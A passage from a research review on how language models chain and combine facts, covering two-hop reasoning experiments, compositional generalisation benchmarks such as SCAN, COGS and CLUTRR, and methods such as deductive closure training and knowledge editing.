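The strongest positive result comes from combining a fact learned in fine-tuning with one learned in the original training. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 invented facts that connect a fictional person to something real, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time and asked, for example, who created Nadia's favourite language. The model had to get the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from its original training.

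Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out steps, well above chance. No document could have linked an invented person to Martin Odersky, so at least some of these answers required chaining. But the model knew both facts for about 65% of the questions, and it chained them in less than a third of those cases.

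Balesni and colleagues first called their paper *The Two-Hop Curse* and claimed in its subtitle that language models don't learn A→C from training on A→B and B→C. The later version, under a new title, still reports complete failure when both facts are invented, but concludes that language models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". It warns against mistaking a remembered answer for reasoning, and against mistaking a failure in an artificial experiment for a general limit. The later conclusion is better supported, because one clear success is enough to refute the claim that these models can't chain facts at all.

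Balesni and colleagues say that chaining works as long as one of the facts is natural, but in their experiment the invented fact always came first. The order matters in small transformers, which can learn to use a stand-alone fact as the first step but not as the second. Llama had probably needed to use facts about Scala in many contexts during training, including as a second step. To show that either order works, the researchers would also need to test real facts followed by invented ones, such as a real person's birthplace and a made-up fact about that town.

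### A fact the model can repeat but not use

Llama chained few of the facts it could recall, and Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traces the failures to how fine-tuning stores a new fact. For example, a model fine-tuned on the fact that a woman has become a citizen of Japan answers "Japan" when asked for her country. But when asked for her country's head of state, it often names the leader of her old country or just answers "Japan".

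Shi tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 213 questions of this kind. With their original knowledge, the models answered 51% to 54% correctly without writing out steps. After ordinary fine-tuning changed the first fact, all three answered about 30% correctly, even though they recalled the new fact almost perfectly. Adding practice questions written by another language model, a method called CaKE, left accuracy at about the same level.

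The model's internal activity suggests why. In the phrase "the country she is a citizen of", the activity at the end of the phrase should resemble the activity for Japan. Fine-tuning hardly moved it in that direction in the middle layers, where the model begins to look up the second fact. Shi replaced this activity with the original model's activity on reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence. This roughly doubled accuracy in Qwen2.5, to about 54%. The model could therefore still look up Japan's head of state when given a usable representation of Japan.

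Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds this requirement to training. It makes the activity at the end of "the country of citizenship of [the person]" more like the activity for "Japan", without using any two-hop questions. Accuracy rose to 62–71%, higher than on the models' original facts.

Shi also repeated Balesni and colleagues' test with one invented fact:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
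| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Added training to represent the bridge, best version | 22% | 20% |
| LEGIBLE | 49% | 41% |
| Second fact alone, with the real item named | 67% | 66% |

Most of the shortfall in this test therefore comes from how fine-tuning stores the first fact. LEGIBLE depends on the model already having a usable representation of the bridge, as it does for Scala or Japan. When both facts are invented, the bridge is a fictional person such as Hay, and the model has also learned Hay's birthplace only through fine-tuning. Shi's results don't show that LEGIBLE would work in that case.

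Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tested a different remedy in small transformers. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, they added training examples that map each bridge to itself, an idea Ma and colleagues later adapted for reversed facts. The networks could then chain facts they had never seen combined. Without these examples, a network can fit both "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth was born in Cork" while using unrelated features for Beth in each.

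### How far models can chain real facts

Newer models chain real facts much better than those of 2024. In tests from January 2026, models had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. The questions were of the form "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. Few documents are likely to mention both rubidium and this novelist, and giving the most common answer to each type of question would score below 5%.

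Some of the prompts added filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives a transformer more positions at which to compute. It helped considerably:

| Model | Two-hop | Two-hop with filler | Three-hop | Three-hop with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

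The much older GPT-4 reached 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop ones. Newer models didn't always do better, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Missing knowledge explains little of the remaining gap, at least for Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly and 96.8% of the chained ones when it could reason in writing.

Gemini's scores are slightly uncertain because users can't switch off its written reasoning. The test therefore supplied the start of each answer and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. Gemini might still have done some hidden reasoning, but the 20-token limit on each response left little room for it, and Gemini's failure on harder questions makes it less likely.

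Those harder questions had four hops, and every model in the January tests scored at or near chance on them. This drop is sharper than results on shorter chains would suggest. If Gemini has a 60% chance of making each link between two facts, it should answer 36% of three-hop questions, close to the 34% it achieved, and about 22% of four-hop questions. This check is rough because the types of question differ between lengths, but it suggests a limit on the number of steps as well as a chance of failure at each one.

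Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra extended that limit to roughly four or five hops, even when some of the facts were fairly obscure. Another OpenAI model, Sol, managed two or three. If Astra runs the same layers more than once, as looped transformers do, it could retrieve facts stored in its early layers on each pass. That could explain its lead, but the scores alone can't establish it.

Models are also better at adding facts than at chaining them. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 89% of questions that asked for the sum of two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. The model can look up both numbers at the same time, as in the comparison experiments with small transformers.

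### Chaining two sentences in a prompt

Putting both facts in the prompt tests chaining separately from storage, because the model doesn't have to retrieve either fact from its weights. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2025), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu ran this kind of test on 64 newly trained models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters. They were trained on one or two trillion tokens of general text. Some were transformers, and others used linear architectures, which compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

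Each prompt gave the birth years of three people, then matched three more people to them by birth year. For example, a model might have to give Bob's birth year from the facts that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. When the prompt gave the year directly, every model was right at least 99% of the time. When the models had to combine two facts, nearly all of them scored within five percentage points of 33.3%, the score expected from guessing among the three years.

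Only the transformers with eight billion parameters did better, at about 50%. A model that worked out a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score. Most of the advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt.

Differences in training and testing may explain why these results seem to conflict with Llama 3 8B's success when Balesni and colleagues put the facts in its prompt. Llama had trained on about 15 times as much text, had been further trained to follow instructions, and saw 20 worked examples before each question. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after their initial training and gave them no examples. Together, the findings suggest that the skill appears late in training on general text, not that eight billion parameters are too few for it.

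Irrelevant facts can still confuse language models that are able to chain two facts. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises. They then trained a three-layer transformer on only this task. It guessed at random for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy. So even a small transformer can do the computation, but most text does little to train this ability.

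By early 2026, large models could reliably chain facts this way. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions when the prompt included a table of every possible answer for each step and repeated the tables and the question several times.

### A general second hop, or more usable facts?

Larger models might chain facts better because they have learned a general way to use one answer to look up the next. Or they might have learned more facts in enough different contexts to use them in the middle of a chain. In that case, more training would make more facts usable, but a newly learned fact could still be as hard to chain as before.

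The results from tests that put the facts in the prompt suggest a general skill, at least in large models. Opus 4.5 could follow arbitrary tables, while Allen-Zhu's smaller models mostly guessed on far simpler prompts. How the models store facts can't explain that difference, because neither test required them to recall any.

When the facts are in the weights, though, how they are stored matters a great deal. Opus 4 scored 31% on the full set of two-hop questions and 52% on a set limited to better-known facts, although Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse on the better-known set. Shi's experiments test the effect of storage more directly. When Qwen2.5 had already learned both facts in a chain, retraining it on the first one with LEGIBLE raised its accuracy from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. Retraining with LEGIBLE added no information and didn't change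 the model's size, so part of what looked like weak reasoning was due to a fact being stored in a form that was hard to use.

Size alone also helped little with newly learned facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 reached 30% accuracy with 7 billion parameters and 38% with 14 billion, while the larger version reached 78% with LEGIBLE. Both versions are small by 2026 standards, so a much larger model might behave differently.

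The evidence supports a mixture of the two explanations. Large models seem to learn a reusable way of chaining facts, but it works only on facts that training has stored where the second lookup can reach them. Researchers could separate the explanations further by repeating Balesni and colleagues' test with two invented facts on models such as Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra. These models can chain many real facts, so if they still scored at chance on the invented ones, the remaining obstacle would be how fine-tuning stores facts. If they succeeded, they would have learned something from scale that GPT-4o had not.

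## Benchmarks of compositional generalisation

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Answering a two-hop question is one example, because it combines two familiar facts in a new way. Cheng and Lippl count transitive inference as another, because the learner has seen A and C separately but never together. Most tests of compositional generalisation use sentences, and the argument behind them dates from 1988.

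### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who learned English from a phrase book would lack it, since one can learn any entry without learning the rest. On their account, speakers have it because they build sentences from parts. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a verb that takes an object, one pattern yields four sentences, including "John loves John". For the same reason, they argued, thoughts must have parts too.

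They expected the same of animals. If an animal can learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, it should also be able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They admitted that this was an empirical question and that they were betting on the answer.

Systematicity requires only that a mind able to represent John loving the girl can also represent the girl loving John. Unlike symmetry, it doesn't imply that she loves him if he loves her. Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated some of the failures in earlier sections when they criticised networks. Hinton had proposed representing a sentence with units that each stand for a person in a role, such as John as the one who loves. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing then connects this unit to the one for John as the person loved. The ranking networks trained with A only in the first slot had this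 problem, and Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to something similar.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can be built to process symbols, but said that the symbols would then explain the systematicity and the network would only implement them. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists, who held that the mind is a neural network at every level. Either they can't explain systematicity, or they explain it by implementing the theory they meant to replace. According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists replied that thought isn't so regular, while others, such as Paul Smolensky, built networks meant to be systematic without classical symbols. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several such models and says that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

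The dilemma matters more to a theory of the human mind than to the question of what networks infer. If a network learned to process symbols through training alone, it would clearly have succeeded at inference, whatever one called the network. The argument still shows that an ordinary network's design doesn't guarantee systematicity, so systematicity has to come from training or from a special design.

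### SCAN: a new verb and longer commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested the argument on the networks then used in machine translation. The SCAN dataset has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network must translate each into a series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

On a random split of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93%. Such tests are easy because the pieces of each test command have usually appeared in training, just not side by side.

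Other splits systematically withheld certain commands from training. In the length split, networks trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. Telling this network the correct number of actions raised its score to 60.2%, so some of its errors came from stopping at the wrong point.

In the "jump" split, the training data contained "jump" only by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of command. The network then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best score was 1.2%. When "turn left" was the command that appeared only by itself, the best score was 90.3%, because the network could learn how the action LTURN combines with other actions from the answers to commands such as "walk left".

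The network's internal representations suggest that it failed on "jump" because it had learned how to do an action twice but not that jumping was the same kind of action as running. Its representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", with cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity of 0.15.

SCAN's training data did not strictly imply how "jump" combines with other words, because one of the five verbs, "turn", follows a different pattern: "walk left" means turning and then walking, but "turn left" is a single action. A learner that has met "jump" only on its own has to assume that it works like "walk", just as a learner given six neighbouring pairs has to assume that the ranking is transitive. People make this assumption readily, but Lake and Baroni's network needed examples of the combinations it was supposed to infer. After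 eight combined "jump" commands in training it got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4%.

### CFQ and COGS: the same parts, rearranged

A split like "jump" both makes a word rare and puts it in new combinations. Daniel Keysers and colleagues designed CFQ to separate these two changes. The network must translate questions such as "Who directed Elysium?" into database queries. The hardest splits keep the frequencies of the parts similar in training and test while making the combinations as different as possible.

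Suppose training contains "Who directed Elysium?" and "Who produced Avatar?", and the test contains "Who directed Avatar?" and "Who produced Elysium?". Each verb and each film is equally common in both sets, so the measure Keysers and colleagues call atom divergence is 0. The sets share no verb-film pairings, so the compound divergence for those pairings is 1, its maximum. The first networks Keysers and colleagues tested scored over 95% on a random split and under 20% on the splits with high compound divergence.

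COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, tests whether a model can translate a sentence into a logical formula for its meaning when familiar words or phrases appear in new grammatical roles. In a lexical test, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). In a structural test, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test ("The pizza in the oven burned"). *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that the first transformers tested scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training and 16–35% on the new combinations.

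### What raised the scores

All of those early scores are history, but the methods that improved them gave the networks very different kinds of help.

Many researchers supply the missing combinations by adding artificial training sentences, made by swapping fragments of existing ones. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point out that such a method does well if it recreates test sentences, in which case the network no longer has to generalise. Pretraining on ordinary text can also supply the missing combinations, on a larger scale. Pretrained language models easily handle "the pizza in the oven" as a subject, but their training text contains countless sentences with similar subjects.

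Other researchers changed only the network or its training settings. In 2021, Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised a transformer's score on COGS from 35% to 81% without adding combinations to the training data or building in rules. Part of the gain came from encoding the distance between words instead of each word's position, and part from adjusting routine choices such as when to stop training. The earlier networks had failed on much of COGS for reasons that had little to do with composition.

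A prompt can give a model the rule. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues had a language model break each SCAN command into shorter ones and translate them in turn, using each answer to build the next. With 14 worked examples, this method got at least 99% right on every split, including the length split, where ordinary chain-of-thought prompting got 16%. The researchers had decided how to break up the commands and showed the model how, so the model only had to follow the procedure reliably, which the networks of 2017 could not have done.

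A fourth kind of help is evidence for the rule. Moisio and colleagues trained small transformers on versions of COGS with more kinds of noun phrase, but never with a prepositional phrase in the subject. They then tested subjects such as "the pizza in the oven". Each row of this table includes the additions above it:

| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.7% |
| Subjects like "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
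| Objects like "a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row already includes extra sentences to match the size of the largest dataset, so more data doesn't explain the rise. Verb tenses add no new kind of noun phrase, and the small gain from them is within the variation between runs. The rise probably occurs because a network trained on many kinds of phrase as both subject and object learns that the two roles accept the same phrases, and extends this to the one kind that appeared only as an object in training. The order of the additions was fixed, so the table can't show which matter most.

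In 120 versions of SCAN, the same researchers held out a verb, a verb-phrase pattern and a pattern for whole commands. Accuracy on all three rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as they added other items of the same type. Earlier work had concluded that transformers handle new words better than new structures. Moisio and colleagues attribute this difference to the datasets, since COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase.

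Their results also complicate the idea behind CFQ. Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy falls as the compound divergence between training and test rises, but adding verbs to SCAN increased both (with a correlation of 0.94). A large difference between the combinations in training and test therefore doesn't by itself make a test hard. Difficulty depends on whether the training combinations show which parts are interchangeable.

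Researchers disagree about whether it is fair to test a network without such evidence. Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a test is fair only if training shows each operation applied to every form of input it will be tested on. The structural tests in COGS fail this standard. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never met, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a network. Both can be right, because people have met many other structures, as Moisio and colleagues' own experiments would suggest.

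Lastly, a network can be trained to infer rules. Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 that training on many small worlds with similar rules might lead a network to learn what the worlds have in common. They tested the idea in 2023. In each training episode, the network received a few commands in a small invented language with their translations, then had to translate new commands. The word meanings and rules changed between episodes, so memorising any one language didn't help. The trained network learned to use new words correctly on both SCAN and COGS, but it still failed on longer outputs and new sentence structures. Levine and colleagues trained their ranking networks the same way, and in both cases the improvement was limited to the kind of inference the network was trained on.

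### Scores in 2026

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two pretrained language models on these benchmarks. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy the right answer token by token, with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for the answer as a whole. They tried two kinds of reward, and the table gives the better score:

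| Test | First results | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | with rewards | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 20.8% | 11.9% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.3% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 16–35% | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, hardest splits | under 20% | 81.1% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% |

Scores on COGS and CFQ improved greatly, as one would expect if pretraining had supplied many of the missing combinations. SCAN's commands are much less like ordinary text. Even with rewards, the models did only slightly better than the small networks of 2017 on its longer commands, and they did worse on "turn left".

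Training with rewards raised scores by a few points in most cases. This advantage largely disappeared when Fu and Liu counted a success if any of several attempts was right. The fine-tuned models could already produce the correct answers but ranked more familiar patterns above them.

Both models are small by 2026 standards, so larger models may score higher. A prompt solved SCAN in 2022, so a low score after fine-tuning shows only how much a model learned from those training examples, and the same model might do better with better instructions.

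### CLUTRR: kinship chains

Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, tested relations directly. In one story, Frank went to the park with his father, Brett, then called his brother Boyd, who went to a baseball game with his son Jim. To work out how Brett and Jim are related, the network has to extract three facts and combine them in two steps. Brett is Frank's father, so he is also the father of Frank's brother Boyd, and because Boyd is Jim's father, Brett is Jim's grandfather.

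Every CLUTRR story has new characters, so memorising facts about a character doesn't help a network. All the rules for combining two relations appear in training, usually in stories with two or three facts, while test stories have up to ten. CLUTRR is therefore the closest of these benchmarks to logical closure, because it tests whether a network trained on stories that need one or two rule applications can keep applying rules until it reaches the answer.

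In 2019, a graph neural network that received the facts as a graph got every story of two or three facts right, including those that required new combinations of rules. The best network that read the stories as text got 67%, and the language model BERT got 37%. All of them got worse as the chains of facts grew longer. The text-based networks did nearly as well as the graph network when the test stories used the same wordings as the training stories, so much of their difficulty was in understanding unfamiliar wording. People working under time pressure got 40–50% on stories with more than three facts, while trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right.

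Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, tested newer language models that wrote out their reasoning:

| Model | 2–3 facts | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87% | 74% | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 57% | 44% | 26% | 19% |

GPT-5.4's decline is about what a constant error rate per step would produce. Stories with two or three facts need 1.5 combining steps on average, so a score of 89% implies that about 93% of steps succeed. At that rate, the groups of longer stories should score roughly 77%, 66% and 54%, slightly below the actual results. There is no sign that the model becomes unable to apply the rules beyond a certain length.

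Chen and Ma also had each model extract only the facts, then used a program with a correct table of rules to combine them. This raised GPT-5.4's score on the longest stories from 60% to 70%. Most of its errors there must therefore come from something other than applying the rules, and Chen and Ma point to mistakes in extracting and linking the facts.

The answer key is another possible source of error. If Frank and Boyd are half-brothers, Brett may not be Boyd's father, and so may not be Jim's grandfather. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives "the father of one's sibling is one's own father" as an example of a kinship rule, which ignores half-siblings, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their data oversimplify kinship. A model that accounts for such cases could be marked wrong, so these scores may understate what the models can infer. Newer models have replaced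 both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

CLUTRR tests only one relation per story, so a model can answer most questions correctly without being consistent about the whole family. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) instead gave models ten facts about a family of 11 people and asked for every relationship among them. No answer needed a chain of more than five links, but every model, including the reasoning models of the time, gave some answers that contradicted its others.

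### Building composition into the network

In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) built a layer whose design matches the task. Ordinary attention compares single items, but this layer keeps a separate record for every pair of people, a and b. It updates each record by looking for a third person, k, such that a suitable relation from a to k can be composed with another from k to b. The layer then runs again on its own results. Each pass can join two chains that the previous pass found, so four passes could cover 16 links.

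The design supplies the form of the rules, and the layer learns their content from the answers to training questions. When given CLUTRR's facts as graphs, the layer correctly answered every story with five to ten facts and learned exactly the 62 rules that the benchmark uses. It got nine shorter stories wrong, and for each of these the benchmark's own rules give two different answers.

A second test used a transitive relation. A frozen language model with seven billion parameters read each sentence, and the layer learned to answer questions of the form "Is X an ancestor of Y?". Training used at most 16 statements at a time. In all six runs, the trained layer answered every question correctly when given 1,000 statements, while the language model alone scored 44%. Because the layer passes on only yes-or-no values, Mohsenvand could check its trained weights exhaustively. The checks proved that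 every layer that had learned the task would answer correctly for any number of statements, as long as the language model read them correctly and the family tree contained no loops.

Reading remains the harder part. On CLUTRR's written stories, the layer raised the language model's score from 33% to 65%, while the best score Mohsenvand cites for a frontier reasoning model is 73%. The layer also takes a lot of computation, since doubling the number of people multiplies the work in each pass by eight.

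### Rules inside trained networks

Mohsenvand's layer contains something Fodor and Pylyshyn would recognise as rules, but its design made that almost inevitable. Evidence from ordinary transformers is more mixed. Moisio and colleagues cite several studies that found representations built from reusable parts, and several more showing that a network can have such representations and still fail on new combinations.

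Compositional generalisation may depend on how cleanly a network separates the parts. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) trained networks on between 4% and 80% of SCAN's commands and measured how much the internal directions for different concepts overlapped. Networks trained on more of the commands had less overlap. Within a single network, the overlap also predicted which combinations it would get wrong, significantly better than chance. This suggests that a network can have reusable parts that interfere with one another, making it systematic for some combinations and unreliable for others, a middle position that the 1988 argument didn't consider.

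### Contamination, and what a solved split shows

A benchmark can keep combinations out of its own training set, but not out of a language model's pretraining data. SCAN has been public since 2017, so models may have read its test items or its grammar. Even a model that hasn't read a benchmark can meet its held-out combinations elsewhere. COGS keeps hedgehogs out of the object position in training, but a model that has read about people feeding hedgehogs has already seen them there. CLUTRR's fresh names and generated stories prevent a model from remembering answers, but the rules of kinship appear throughout ordinary text. CLUTRR therefore mostly tests whether a current language model can apply those rules, whereas the networks of 2019 had to learn them from the benchmark as well.

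Invented material avoids this, as it did in the two-hop experiments. *PBEBench* (2025), inspired by historical linguistics, tests whether a model can write a multi-step program that turns example inputs into their outputs. It separates models with and without written reasoning more clearly than CLUTRR does. Other successors include gSCAN, whose commands depend on a visual scene, SLOG, which adds more new structures to COGS, and *ClassicLogic* (2026), which uses puzzle games.

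Passing one split is weak evidence of a general ability, even without contamination. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. Convolutional networks soon did better on it than Lake and Baroni's networks, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that the convolutional networks' errors followed no pattern, as if they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

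Lake and Baroni had seen something similar in their best result. One network that passed the "turn left" test made only 45 mistakes, all in commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the first command would almost certainly understand the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn said human minds don't have this kind of gap.

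## Facts in the prompt, facts in the weights, and training on implied facts

Language models can often reverse or chain facts in a prompt when they can't do so with facts learned in training. Most tests that found this difference also changed other things. Berglund and colleagues, for example, put a single fact and three worked examples in the prompt, but fine-tuned on thousands of documents. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison by giving one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same documents either as a prompt or as fine-tuning data, then asking it the same multiple-choice questions. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents partly repeated one another and the model did worse with very long prompts.

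### The same facts in both places

The model had to choose which of four names matched a description of one of Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. It scored nearly 100% with the documents in the prompt but nearly zero after fine-tuning, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model chose names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question was, so its low score partly reflects a preference for familiar answers.

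Coda-Forno and colleagues also used made-up comparisons about femp and glon, and the prompt's advantage was smaller there. The nonsense words may be the reason, since the prompt score also dropped when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

Another dataset had 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model had to choose the right conclusion about troff and yomp from six statements. Fine-tuned models did better than chance, but Lampinen and colleagues think this could come from word association. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may produce "All X include Z" just because the words go together. The same association gives a wrong answer if "some" replaces "all". Putting the premises in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning on them.

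The richest dataset was a hierarchy of 110 categories, copied from real animals and objects but with nonsense words for the nouns, verbs and adjectives. If gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony, just as dogs are warm-blooded because mammals are. Models again did better on reversals and two-step inferences when the facts were in the prompt rather than in the weights. Putting the facts in the prompt hardly helped on the hardest test, in which the documents gave only a category's parent and the questions covered everything that followed from it.

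Fine-tuning alone also beat chance on reversals in this hierarchy, but this may not be an exception to the reversal curse. A model that has learned that eagles have wings can associate eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles". In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues removed most of these clues by taking the wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy, and scores fell. A reversal test built on many related facts can therefore overstate how much a model infers.

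Putting facts in the prompt doesn't always work better than fine-tuning on them. Lampinen and colleagues found that a smaller Gemini model did worse on two-step inferences with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. They tested only Gemini models.

### Training on the model's own inferences

If a model draws better inferences from facts in its prompt than from facts in its weights, it can write those inferences down and be trained on them. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model a single sentence and asked for rephrasings and consequences. In a separate prompt, they gave it the whole training set and asked what followed from one document combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original documents plus this new text brought the celebrity score close to the score with the facts in the prompt, and it did better than prompting on many tests of the hierarchy.

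Training on each sentence separately also helped. When a fact appears twice in a document, the first mention makes the second easy to predict, so the model probably learns less from the second.

The new text contains reversed facts, so the fine-tuned model gets direct practice at producing "Alice" after "Bob". The model infers these reversals earlier, while writing the text. The researchers also steered it by including a reversal among the worked examples in their single-sentence prompt, turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".

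*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) adds a check for consistency. The researchers start from a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself, and prompt the model for statements that follow from the seed and statements that contradict it. The model then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The researchers pick the most probable set of true and false labels that is consistent, meaning that if the seed is true, the statements that follow from it are true and those that contradict it are false. They fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

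Suppose the seed is "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The model gives 0.1 to an implication, "Japan has had no emperor since Meiji", and 0.9 to a contradiction, "Meiji's son became emperor". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which scores 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006. If the seed is false, the other two statements can take any label, and the highest score comes from labeling the implication false and the contradiction true, 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. This score is higher, so the seed is labeled false, even though the model had rated it probably true.

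When the seed is a new fact to add to the model, its label is fixed as true. One such seed was the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom, from which the model generated "The UK is famous for country music". The model also combined the seed with a fact already in its weights, that the steam train was invented in the UK, to conclude that country music and the steam train came from the same country.

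The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the best version for each number of edits, and compares the first row with ordinary prompting and the others with ordinary fine-tuning:

| Test | Ordinary method | Deductive Closure Training |
|---|---|---|
| Judging claims true or false, with seeds from the model | 71.7% | 83.5% |
| Multi-hop questions after 10 edits | 0.7% | 41.7% |
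| Multi-hop questions after 1,000 edits | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| Naming a celebrity from a parent | 2.2% | 48.3% |
| Naming a person from a description | 3.7% | 10.7% |

Without the consistency check, the score in the first row was 77.5%. The model also contradicted itself less. Given two similar claims, only one of which was true, it called both true 19.2% of the time, down from 34.4%.

The score in the last row is low because the prompt asked for implications in general, and the model rarely gave the reversed statement. In a hand-checked sample, it reversed only 6% of the statements that put the name before the description. It reversed 22% of the statements about parents, still well below the 48.3% accuracy on those questions. The sample was small, and because the celebrities were real, Llama may already have been trained on some of the pairs. Either way, a model that can reverse a fact when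 asked to won't necessarily do so when asked what the fact implies.

### Changing one fact

Editing a fact is harder than adding one, because some old conclusions become false while others have to stay. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for this problem. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Prince should then be Carminowe's sibling, by symmetry, and the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should include Carminowe, because Prince founded it. Prince's mother and existing sister should stay the same.

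The researchers tested three methods for editing facts in a model's weights. They counted only edits that had worked and only questions for which the model already knew the background facts. Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66%, even with easy questions included, such as asking about Prince under his full name. On questions about logical implications, which include symmetry and transitivity, the method ROME scored 53.8% with the model GPT-J for edits about randomly chosen entities but 5.5% for edits about popular ones, perhaps because a popular entity has more facts connected to it.

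Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better overall. On logical implications for popular entities, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 57% with this prompt, compared with 22% with ROME. GPT-3 scored only 31% with a similar prompt, apparently because it often declined to answer. Models can therefore use a fact more easily when it is in the prompt, but they don't always do so.

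Later papers disagree about which implications are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worst on two-hop questions, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical implications the most challenging. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that the answer depends on the editing method. With GPT-2, the method MEND scored 39% on logical implications and at most 17% on either kind of two-hop question, while ROME scored 27% on logical implications and about 38% on two-hop questions.

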